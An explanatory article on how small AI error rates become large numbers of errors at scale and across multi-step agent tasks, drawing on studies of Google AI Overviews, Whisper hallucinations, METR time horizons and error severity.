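# Why a 99 percent reliable language model can still be unusable at scale: error rates and the decision to stop checking AI output

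## From an error rate to a number of errors

People usually state a language model's reliability as the percentage of its answers that are right. A rate of 99 percent is excellent for someone with ten questions. But an organisation that takes a million answers from the same model gets about 10,000 wrong ones, and nothing marks which ones they are. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer does and on whether anyone checks the answers before they take effect.

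If someone reads each answer before it is used, a 1 percent error rate is mostly a nuisance, because the reader corrects the occasional mistake. But people read far more slowly than models write, so at high volume checking the answers soon costs more than generating them, and the organisation has a strong reason to stop checking. The 1 percent of answers that are wrong then go out uncorrected. A model can therefore be very useful to people who check its work and still be too unreliable to run unchecked.

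The unit of output is whatever someone counts as right or wrong, such as a single claim, an answer, a document or a whole task. The error rate, written p, is the share of units that are wrong, so a 99 percent reliable model has p = 1 percent. Volume, written N, is the number of units the model produces in a given period. Engineers describe high reliability by counting nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three, and each further nine cuts the errors by a factor of ten. Review means that a person examines an output before it takes effect, as when a lawyer reads a contract summary before sending it on. Unchecked output takes effect without review, as when a search engine shows an answer straight to the public. Users may spot a mistake, but they usually searched because they did not know the answer.

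### The unit of output

"99 percent reliable" has no definite meaning without a unit. If a page contains 50 factual claims, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent (a mistake in one claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another), the chance that the whole page is free of error is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 0.605. About two such pages in five contain at least one mistake. Text that is 99 percent reliable per claim is therefore about 60 percent reliable per page.

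Run the other way, the calculation shows how much a buyer asks for by changing one word. For 99 percent of such pages to be clean, each claim must be right about 99.98 percent of the time, or wrong about once in 5,000. That is an error rate some fifty times lower than 1 percent. (The same multiplication applies to the steps of a long task, which the next section takes up.)

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined 7,583 AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above the ordinary results of many Google searches, collected in March and April 2026. A language model split each overview into single factual claims, about 13 apiece, and compared every claim with the web pages that the overview cited. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0 percent lacked support in those pages, and only 41.9 percent of overviews had support for every claim.

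An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Most of the unsupported claims were ones that no cited page mentioned, and a cited page directly contradicted only 2.7 percent of claims. The team also could not read social media and video pages. If every claim marked unsupported in an overview citing such a page were actually supported, the 11 percent would fall to about 5 percent. Even with these caveats, the drop from 89 percent to 42 percent comes entirely from counting summaries instead of claims.

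If unsupported claims in these overviews occurred independently, an overview of 13 claims would have none about 22 percent of the time, roughly half as often as the overviews in the study did. The gap arises partly because overviews vary in length and short ones have fewer chances to fail, and partly because unsupported claims cluster in the same overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support, which would almost never happen in a 13-claim overview if errors were independent. Clustering puts the same number of unsupported claims into fewer documents, so a calculation that assumes independence will tend to overstate how many documents are flawed.

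### Expected errors, and the chance of at least one

The expected number of errors is the volume times the error rate, N × p. This is an average over many such periods, and it holds whether or not the errors are independent. For a model that produces the same number of outputs every day, the formula gives the following.

| Reliability | Error rate | Errors a day at 1,000 outputs | At 1 million | At 1 billion |
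|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nines (99%) | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Three nines (99.9%) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Four nines (99.99%) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Five nines (99.999%) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 |

A service that grows tenfold needs one more nine of reliability to keep its daily number of errors the same, and one that grows a thousandfold needs three more. For example, a service that produces a billion outputs a day at five nines makes as many errors as one that produces a million a day at two nines.

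Sometimes the total matters less than whether an error happens at all. If each unit is right with probability 1 − p and errors are independent, all N are right with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 1,000 outputs a day, that chance is over 99.99 percent at two nines, 63 percent at three, 9.5 percent at four and 1 percent at five. When N × p is well below 1, the chance of an error is approximately N × p. Once N × p exceeds 4 or 5, an error in the period is almost certain and only the number of errors is of interest.

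This second formula is useful for rare and grave mistakes. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 100 million answers, a reliability of eight nines for that kind of failure. At a million answers a day, the expected number of such failures over a year is 3.65, and the chance of at least one is about 97 percent. The operator can expect one every few months, even though no tester is ever likely to see one.

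The number of errors can mislead, though, because it grows with volume while the risk to any one user stays the same. Someone who asks a 99 percent reliable model ten questions a day gets a wrong answer about every ten days, whether the service has a thousand users or a billion, and may find that acceptable. A large system also produces many correct answers, so a high error count is weak evidence that the system is bad. The total matters most to those responsible for it, such as the company that must deal with the complaints. A later section covers how to weigh the number of errors against the harm each one causes.

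### The AI Overviews test

The best-known attempt to turn an error rate into a count concerns Google's AI Overviews. At the request of the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi put 4,326 questions to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Oumi captured each overview as a screenshot, converted it to text and had another language model, GPT-5, compare the text with the known answer.

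In October, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, 85 percent were correct. In February, with Gemini 3, 91 percent were correct. The error rate therefore fell by two fifths, from 15 percent to 9 percent. One of the incorrect overviews said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986.

The Times multiplied this error rate by Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that the feature gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour (the article also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*). Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is 51 million. Think with Google, the company's own marketing site, gives the same figure for annual searches, but it is probably too low by now, since Search Engine Journal (2026) reported that searches reached a record in the first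 quarter of 2026.

That calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, but many do not. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, repeated it assuming that half of all searches produce one, and got 225 billion wrong overviews a year, or 616 million a day.

A reasonable guess is that half of all searches show an AI overview. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 queries typical of real users in December 2025 and got an overview for 51.5 percent of them. The share varies widely with the kind of query. The same team got overviews for only 8.1 percent of trending searches, meaning those with high or rising popularity. Xu and colleagues, who sampled only trending searches, found overviews on 13.7 percent overall and on 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The table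 below applies three possible shares to 5 trillion searches a year, first at the reliability that Oumi measured and then at 99 percent.

| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong overviews an hour at 91% correct | At 99% correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51 million | 5.7 million |
| Half | 26 million | 2.9 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million | 0.8 million |

"Tens of millions an hour" therefore still holds after the most likely correction, but it would not hold at the lowest of these shares. If half of all searches show an overview, 99 percent accuracy would leave close to 3 million wrong overviews an hour.

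The error rate is the weaker of the two inputs. Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes", that the benchmark contained wrong answers, and that it "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The last criticism is a strong one, because Wei and colleagues made the test hard by collecting questions adversarially against the answers of GPT-4, an older model. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that a question was included only if at least one AI model had failed on it. A model is much more likely to correctly answer an ordinary search for a country's capital or a film's running time, so the error rate on everyday searches could be well below 9 percent.

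*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Google's corrected version of the question set, keeps about a quarter of the questions and supplies checked answers. In response to the complaint about wrong reference answers, Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. This is a fair reply to that complaint, but it doesn't address the other one, because the corrected questions come from the same hard collection.

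The 9 percent figure may also be too low, because Oumi's correctness score covers only the answer to the question asked, and an overview usually contains several further statements. When Oumi checked all the claims against the cited sources, it found support for 67 percent of them, and only 39 percent of overviews were both correct and fully supported. The same set of overviews can therefore score 91, 67 or 39 percent, depending on the unit measured and on what counts as a failure.

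The result may not hold for all overviews, because Oumi analysed only those whose citations led to an exact passage it could retrieve, and these may differ from the rest. Google's system can also give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search seconds apart, so the unit counted has to be an answer on a particular occasion. The system could still give a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly in February.

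The Decoder raises a different objection, that the study did not compare the overviews with ordinary search results. Web pages contain errors too, and someone who reads the first few results may end up no better informed than someone who reads the overview. The count of wrong overviews covers every error shown, and another experiment would be needed to find out how many of them replaced a correct answer that the searcher would otherwise have found.

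For a newer measurement, reported in *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians wrote separate grading criteria for each question. A language model, GPT-4.1, applied those criteria to the overviews. For 861 overviews, the criteria included a general requirement that the answer contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4 percent of those overviews met it.

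That looks like a slight improvement on Oumi's 91 percent, but the subject, questions and grading all differ, so the two figures don't show a trend. For 2,065 questions in the same study, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that a good answer should avoid. One example was the advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews for these questions, 22.2 percent contained at least one such claim. Among overviews that had passed the general check, the figure was 28 percent. Graders who check only whether anything is wrong seem to miss many errors that they would find if they were looking for a specific one, and most published accuracy figures come from this general kind of grading.

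Agnoli and colleagues note that HealthBench questions run longer than typical searches and that their data cover three days, and they advise readers to treat the scores as comparisons, not absolute rates. Their caution is warranted, since they estimate that the cited pages support about 57 percent of the cited statements in health overviews, whereas Xu and colleagues put the supported share of health claims at 95 percent. Agnoli's team used long, often complicated questions and a strict automatic checker. Xu's team used a different checker on 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Anyone multiplying either rate by Google's search volume would first have to decide which kind of question makes up that volume.

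### Whisper and the invented sentence

In Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recogniser, the part that writes the transcript works as a language model guided by the sound. Where the recording contains little or no speech, that guidance is weak, and Whisper may produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. Researchers call these sentences hallucinations. They are harder to notice than misheard words because they read well and nothing in the transcript marks them as errors.

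*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the 2024 study that made the problem widely known. Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, taken from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings on aphasia, a language disorder. Roughly 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38 percent of those inventions were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority.

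About 99 percent of the transcripts contained no invented text. Still, about 130 of the 13,000 transcripts had inventions, and about 50 of those were harmful. A service that transcribed a million similar clips would produce around 10,000 transcripts with inventions, about 3,800 of them harmful. Inventions were more common for speakers who made longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia, so people with aphasia were less likely to get a faithful transcript.

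That result measured Whisper as it was then, on one kind of recording, but the fault persists. Zolkepli reports that Whisper's large-v3 version is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, far more than its nearest open rivals, and tested it on audio with no speech, where the only correct transcript is an empty one. It produced words on 61.9 percent of 42 clips of room tone, 97 percent of 600 clips of music and 90 percent of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a stray full stop also counts as an error, the error rate is 100 percent for all three groups.

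Other recent tests of the same version on speechless audio gave rates that are just as hard to reconcile with 1 percent:

- Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found invented text for 40.3 percent of 301,317 files. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35 percent of the cases.
- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9 percent, which they cut to 27.3 percent by altering the model's internal signals.
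- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, left Whisper's built-in filter for silence switched on and still got text for 44 percent of 800 clips of everyday sounds. Their own remedy brought this down to 8 percent, at the price of discarding some genuine speech.

The AphasiaBank clips were recordings of people talking, with pauses, while the later tests consist entirely of material on which Whisper fails, so these figures do not mean that the program has become forty or ninety times worse since 2024. Zolkepli shows how much the choice of audio matters. He ran Whisper on several collections, 8,000 clips from each, and searched for two clear signs of failure: words where a separate detector found no speech, and long runs of repetition. Carefully prepared recordings of people reading aloud yielded one such clip,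 a rate of about 0.01 percent, which is close to four nines of reliability for this kind of failure. For YouTube clips with heavy background noise, the rate was 54.7 percent.

An error rate therefore depends on the model, the inputs it receives, and the other components used with it. Barański and colleagues mixed speech with noise and found signs of hallucination in about 21 percent of Whisper's transcripts. When they first used a good speech detector to remove the stretches without a voice, the share fell to 0.2 percent. Their method detects only repetitions and phrases from a known list, so it could have missed new inventions. Even so, the speech detector reduced the measured rate about a hundredfold without any change to the model, which is a larger improvement than most model upgrades bring.

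An invented sentence could do the most damage in medical transcription, since a made-up symptom or dose in a patient's record may look as credible as a real one. Barański and colleagues mention that an operator transcribing a physician's speech could safely delete stock phrases such as subtitle credits. But none of these studies measured Whisper in a clinic, and their rates do not transfer to one. A consultation contains speech of ordinary quality and silences while the doctor types or examines the patient, so it falls somewhere between audiobook-style reading and background noise. The measured failure rates for those two differ by a factor of several thousand.

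## How small error rates multiply within one task

The multiplication that turns 99 percent reliable claims into 60 percent reliable pages also applies to the steps of a task. It often does more harm there, because one wrong step can ruin the whole task, while a page with one wrong claim is still mostly right. If a model books a trip and gets only the flight date wrong, the traveller has no use for the rest of the booking.

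This matters most for agents, language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running code and reading the results. Usually nobody checks the intermediate steps, so each step builds on unchecked output from the one before.

### The series rule

Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability p, and the task succeeds only if every step does. If failures are independent, the steps' probabilities of success multiply, so the task succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n. The same formula gives the probability that a batch of n outputs contains no errors.

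A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds at a 69-step task about half the time and at a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because the result depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of errors in the task. A hundred steps at 99 percent and a thousand steps at 99.9 percent both produce one error on average, so both succeed about 37 percent of the time. Dividing the task into smaller steps also makes little difference, as long as the error rate is measured for those same steps, because splitting every step in two doubles n and roughly halves p.

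Solving the formula for p gives the error rate per step that a target requires. If the whole task should succeed at rate s, then p = 1 − s^(1/n). For high targets, this is close to (1 − s)/n, the task's allowed failure rate divided by the number of steps. A 100-step task that should succeed 99 percent of the time can therefore have only about one error in 10,000 steps, which means each step must be about 99.99 percent reliable. For the same target, each step of a 10,000-step task would have to be about 99.9999 percent reliable.

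Reliability engineers call this formula Lusser's law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. It describes machines whose parts are in series, meaning that the machine fails if any part does. The machine's reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities, even when those differ. For example, if one part works 95 percent of the time and the other works 80 percent of the time, the machine works 76 percent of the time. Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out the special case of equally reliable parts, which is the formula above.

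The general version is often more useful for language models because the steps of a task can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose 99 steps are each 99.99 percent reliable and one is 90 percent reliable. The task then succeeds 89 percent of the time. Removing every error from the 99 good steps would raise that to 90 percent, while making the bad step as reliable as the others would raise it to 99 percent.

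### Sixteen attempts at easy questions

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a good test of the independence assumption. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as the names or the layout of the picture.

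Every model answered every question six times, without tools, and another language model graded the answers. From these runs the team calculated several scores:

- pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a question is right, which is what people usually mean by accuracy.
- pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts at the same question is right.
- pass^4 is the chance that all four attempts are right. If a model gets a question right on five of its six runs, only 5 of the 15 ways of choosing four runs avoid the mistake, so its pass^4 on that question is one third.
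- Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 attempts in a family are right, four at each of its four questions.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding on 97.8 percent of single attempts and on all 16 attempts in 92.4 percent of families. If its errors were independent, the series rule would put the second figure at 0.978 to the 16th power, or about 70 percent.

The table below compares the measured scores of six models with two predictions. The first assumes that all 16 attempts are independent. The second uses the measured pass^4, which accounts for errors that recur on the same question, and assumes independence only between the four questions.

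| Model | One attempt | All 16, if every attempt is independent | All 16, if only the questions are independent | All 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

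The first prediction is far too low for every model, so failures cluster strongly. The second is within 4 percentage points of the truth for all but the weakest model, so most of the clustering happens within single questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's published scores imply that its 73 wrong answers, out of 3,264, came from only about 14 questions, and that it got about 11 of those wrong every time. If the errors were independent, they would have been spread across nearly 70 questions. Retrying hardly helps with these repeated errors, and the model's pass@4 is 97.9 percent, only 0.1 percentage points above its single-attempt accuracy.

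Failures on different questions are nearly independent, even when the questions are closely related. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had a failure on only one of the four questions. Most tasks consist of different steps rather than one repeated step, so the series rule is more useful than it appears from the 92.4 percent figure. For a task of 16 different questions of this difficulty, 70 percent is probably a better forecast than 92 percent.

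Some errors do appear in one run but not another. When Kelly and colleagues set GPT-6.2 Astra to reason less before answering, its accuracy on single attempts fell by about 3 points, to 94.9 percent, but its score for getting all 16 attempts right fell by 18 points, to 74.3 percent. Its pass@4 stayed at 97.9 percent, so another attempt would have avoided most of the extra errors. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions a model always failed, and half from questions it sometimes failed.

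The team chose questions that earlier models had failed, so these scores reflect more errors than a random sample of everyday questions would produce. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and the variants passed a similar filter. The selection may also exaggerate the clustering, since it favours questions with a particular trap. In one family, for example, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and the other three questions caused few problems.

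The questions are also a little harder than the title suggests. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, even after the team had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people could solve. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent on all 16 attempts for text-only families, and between 64 and 89 percent for families that included pictures.

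### Mistakes that agents repair, and mistakes that spread

The exam's questions stand alone, so a wrong answer to one can't affect the next. In a real task, the steps depend on each other, which can make the success rate higher or lower than the series rule predicts.

The success rate is higher if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes. A coding agent that misspells a variable will usually see an error message when it runs the program, and can then fix it. If p is the error rate per step and r is the share of errors that the agent repairs in time, the effective error rate per step is p × (1 − r). An agent that errs at 1 percent of steps completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time if it repairs no errors, 61 percent if it repairs half, and 90 percent if it repairs nine in ten, which is equivalent to 99.9 percent reliability at each step.

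An agent is best able to repair its errors when something in the task makes them visible. A crash shows the agent that its program has a bug, but if it copies a wrong figure from a report, it has no particular reason to look back. Developers can also lower the effective error rate, for instance by taking a vote over several attempts at each step, a method covered later with other automatic checks.

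The success rate is lower if one mistake makes others more likely. Many mistakes don't end the task, although the series rule counts it as lost at the first error. An agent may misread a minor requirement or fill its notes with irrelevant output and still be able to finish, but it is then more likely to go wrong at each later step. If the error rate rises steadily from 1 percent at the first step to 3 percent at the hundredth, the task succeeds about 13 percent of the time. Someone who tested the agent on single steps, each from a fresh start, would measure a 1 percent error rate and expect the task to succeed 37 percent of the time.

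The error rate can also understate the damage when later steps depend on an earlier mistake. Suppose an agent opens the wrong customer's record at step 3 of a 100-step task and performs every other step correctly. It has made only one error, but every change after step 3 is made to the wrong record.

### How success falls with the length of a task

Comparing success rates on short and long tasks gives some idea of how these effects balance out. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human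 needs, and reports the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent, which it calls time horizons. These lengths are in human working time, and agents are typically several times faster.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) offered a simple explanation of METR's early results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would take to do the task. If so, its success rate declines exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

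If h is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). This is the series rule with each minute of human work counted as a step. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, another edition of the paper, gives much the same rationale, that an agent has to get past a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. The formula predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50 percent of the time, and that the tasks it completes 99 percent of the time are one 69th as long. The number 69 appears again because a task of 69 steps, each 99 percent reliable, succeeds about half the time.

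Later results did not fit a constant failure rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR's task lengths for GPT-5, a 2025 model, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. With a constant failure rate, the 80 percent length would have been about 44 minutes, so GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than its half-life implied.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which is common in medical survival analysis. The chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the overall time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. If k equals 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the rate falls over time, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton found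 k below 1 for every model tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans.

This changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, and estimated k at around 0.6 for most of them. Newer models fail less often throughout a task, but their k has changed little. Compared with a constant failure rate, a lower k means more success on tasks longer than the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and less success on shorter ones.

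Hamilton reads the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, and that humans are better at it. That may be right, but a mixture of tasks would produce the same pattern even if agents never overcame a problem. Suppose some tasks suit a model perfectly and others contain something it can't do. The unsuitable tasks cause most of the failures, so the tasks still going well after an hour are mostly suitable ones, and the failure rate drops.

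METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that this explains at least part of the effect. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kelly and colleagues found similar clustering on much shorter questions. Hamilton's analysis uses only the human time for each task and whether the agent succeeded, so it can't distinguish repair from a mixture of tasks. Hamilton makes a similar point, noting that the longer tasks in the data are also harder.

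### The task length at 99 percent success

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November. METR had already warned that its older set of tasks could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours, and the update adds much longer tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are for 50 percent success, so such a model presumably fails about half of the week-long tasks it attempts.

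Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says the 80 percent length is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review, and that it is always much shorter. The newest 80 percent figure available, 3 to 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, is less well sourced. It comes from gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*, an AI-generated news item. Even at that length, one task in five fails, which is twenty times the error rate of a 99 percent reliable model.

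METR gives no task length for 99 percent reliability. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, for which it is harder to get dependable human completion times. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, because a task that nobody can pass looks the same as a genuine failure. The table therefore extrapolates the length for a model that completes half of all 40-hour tasks, first with Ord's constant failure rate and then with the falling rate that k = 0.6 implies.

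| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a week may thus be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person between 2 minutes and half an hour. METR's curve, the log-logistic, is a third option and fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord calculates that the task length at which a model is 99 percent reliable is 20 times as long under the log-logistic as under the Weibull. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in principle, but concludes that lengths at 99 percent are "deeply uncertain".

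By comparison, the 50 percent lengths are fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change these lengths by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) estimated that capping task lengths at 8 hours would lower them by 10 to 15 percent. The curves agree in the middle, where most of the data lie, and diverge at the ends. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates, around 0.01 percent, would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's set has about 230.

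Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a human 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. The two estimates of 2 and 35 minutes lie almost exactly at the ends of this range. Within it, the time a human needs is a weak predictor of whether a model will succeed, so a small change in the required success rate could move the estimate from one end to the other. For tasks this short, it may be better to measure reliability directly on the kind of task in question than to infer it from length.

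METR expects task lengths at higher success rates to follow the same trend as those at 50 and 80 percent. If they do, and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, models with a constant failure rate would take about 22 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99 percent of the time, because the 99 percent length has to grow 69-fold. With k = 0.6, it has to grow more than a thousandfold, which takes about three years. Models that reliably do a week's work could therefore arrive in 2028 or 2029, but this estimate is at least as uncertain as the curves it is based on.

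These lengths also depend on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR (2026) applied the same method to other kinds of work and found similar lengths for mathematics, but lengths 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. In its November update, models also did worse on tasks that call for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

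Work inside AI companies also seems harder than the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates of the length of task that models can complete with 80 percent success. The METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had to extrapolate those estimates from other benchmark scores, which may explain part of the gap. If the gap is real and applies equally at 99 percent, the 35 minutes in the table would shrink to about one minute.

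Dividing a long job into short tasks for agents helps only if a person or an automatic check catches the failed tasks before the next ones build on them. Without such checks, a 40-hour job made up of 69 tasks of 35 minutes, each 99 percent reliable, fails half the time if all of them have to succeed.

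## Why one average hides different kinds of failure

The calculations so far weight all errors equally. An organisation also needs to know how bad the errors are, whom they affect and whether the error rate will stay the same. Two systems with the same 1 percent error rate can differ so much on these points that only one of them can run unchecked.

### Severity

Suppose two systems each pay 10,000 invoices and get 100 of them wrong. The first system's errors cost $1 each to fix. The second makes 99 errors that also cost $1 each to fix, and sends one payment of $100,000 to a stranger who keeps it. Both systems are 99 percent reliable, but the first loses $100 and the second loses $100,099. The average loss per error, written L, is $1 for the first system and about $1,001 for the second.

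Better accuracy may barely reduce the second system's losses. Removing all 99 slips would raise its reliability from 99 percent to 99.99 percent but cut its losses by only 0.1 percent. The other 99.9 percent comes from the one lost payment, and preventing that error alone would hardly change the system's reliability.

A test can easily miss the error that matters most. If the system loses such a payment once in 10,000 invoices on average, a test on 1,000 invoices has a 90 percent chance of including no such loss. In that case, the tester would find only about ten slips and estimate L at $1, roughly a thousand times too low.

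The usual score for programs that read text from images counts wrong characters, regardless of how they affect the meaning. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, describe one program that writes "strategicallv" for "strategically", which any reader can correct, and another that changes an agency's acronym from AGFD to ACFD, which a reader cannot notice. They had a language model rate the severity of about 85 errors in each of three languages and compared its ratings with those of human readers. The tenth of the errors that the model rated most severe contained 81 to 92 percent of the damage in the tenth that the readers rated most severe. When they ranked errors by the usual score instead, the figure was 29 to 55 percent.

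The text Whisper invented when transcribing the AphasiaBank recordings varied just as widely, though each instance counts as one hallucination. Some transcripts repeated the speaker's own words in a loop, which can be confusing but may preserve the meaning. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, in which Whisper correctly transcribed a remark about a boy and an umbrella, then added that he had killed a number of people.

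*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested whether language models with equal error rates differ in how severe their errors are. Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 models with downloadable weights and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6 percent wrong. To compare their worst errors, Wang used a formula from earthquake research, which makes the number of errors of at least severity m proportional to 10^(−b × m). Wang estimated b at 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. At the upper end of the scale, each extra point of severity therefore reduces the number of errors at least that severe by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral.

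Among the 210 possible pairs of the 21 models, Wang found 85 with similar error rates but clearly different values of b when using human ratings, and 31 when language models did the grading. The lower count is safer because the human raters scored only 519 answers, from 15 of the 21 models. The ranking of models also changed almost completely when Wang merged the nine levels of the scale into five. Still, when Wang used errors on easy questions to forecast the number of severe errors on hard ones, the forecast was too low for 17 of the 21 models.

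Severity also depends on what would have happened without the system. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the AI system. Most of these were omissions, which are hard to spot because the advice contains nothing that looks wrong. But a hypothetical adviser that never recommended anything would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, so even the worst system did better than no advice.

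### Concentration

Suppose a service processes 950,000 English documents with an error rate of 0.5 percent and 50,000 documents in other languages with an error rate of 10.5 percent. It makes 4,750 errors on the first group and 5,250 on the second. The overall error rate is 1 percent, even though people who write in other languages get a wrong result for more than one in ten documents.

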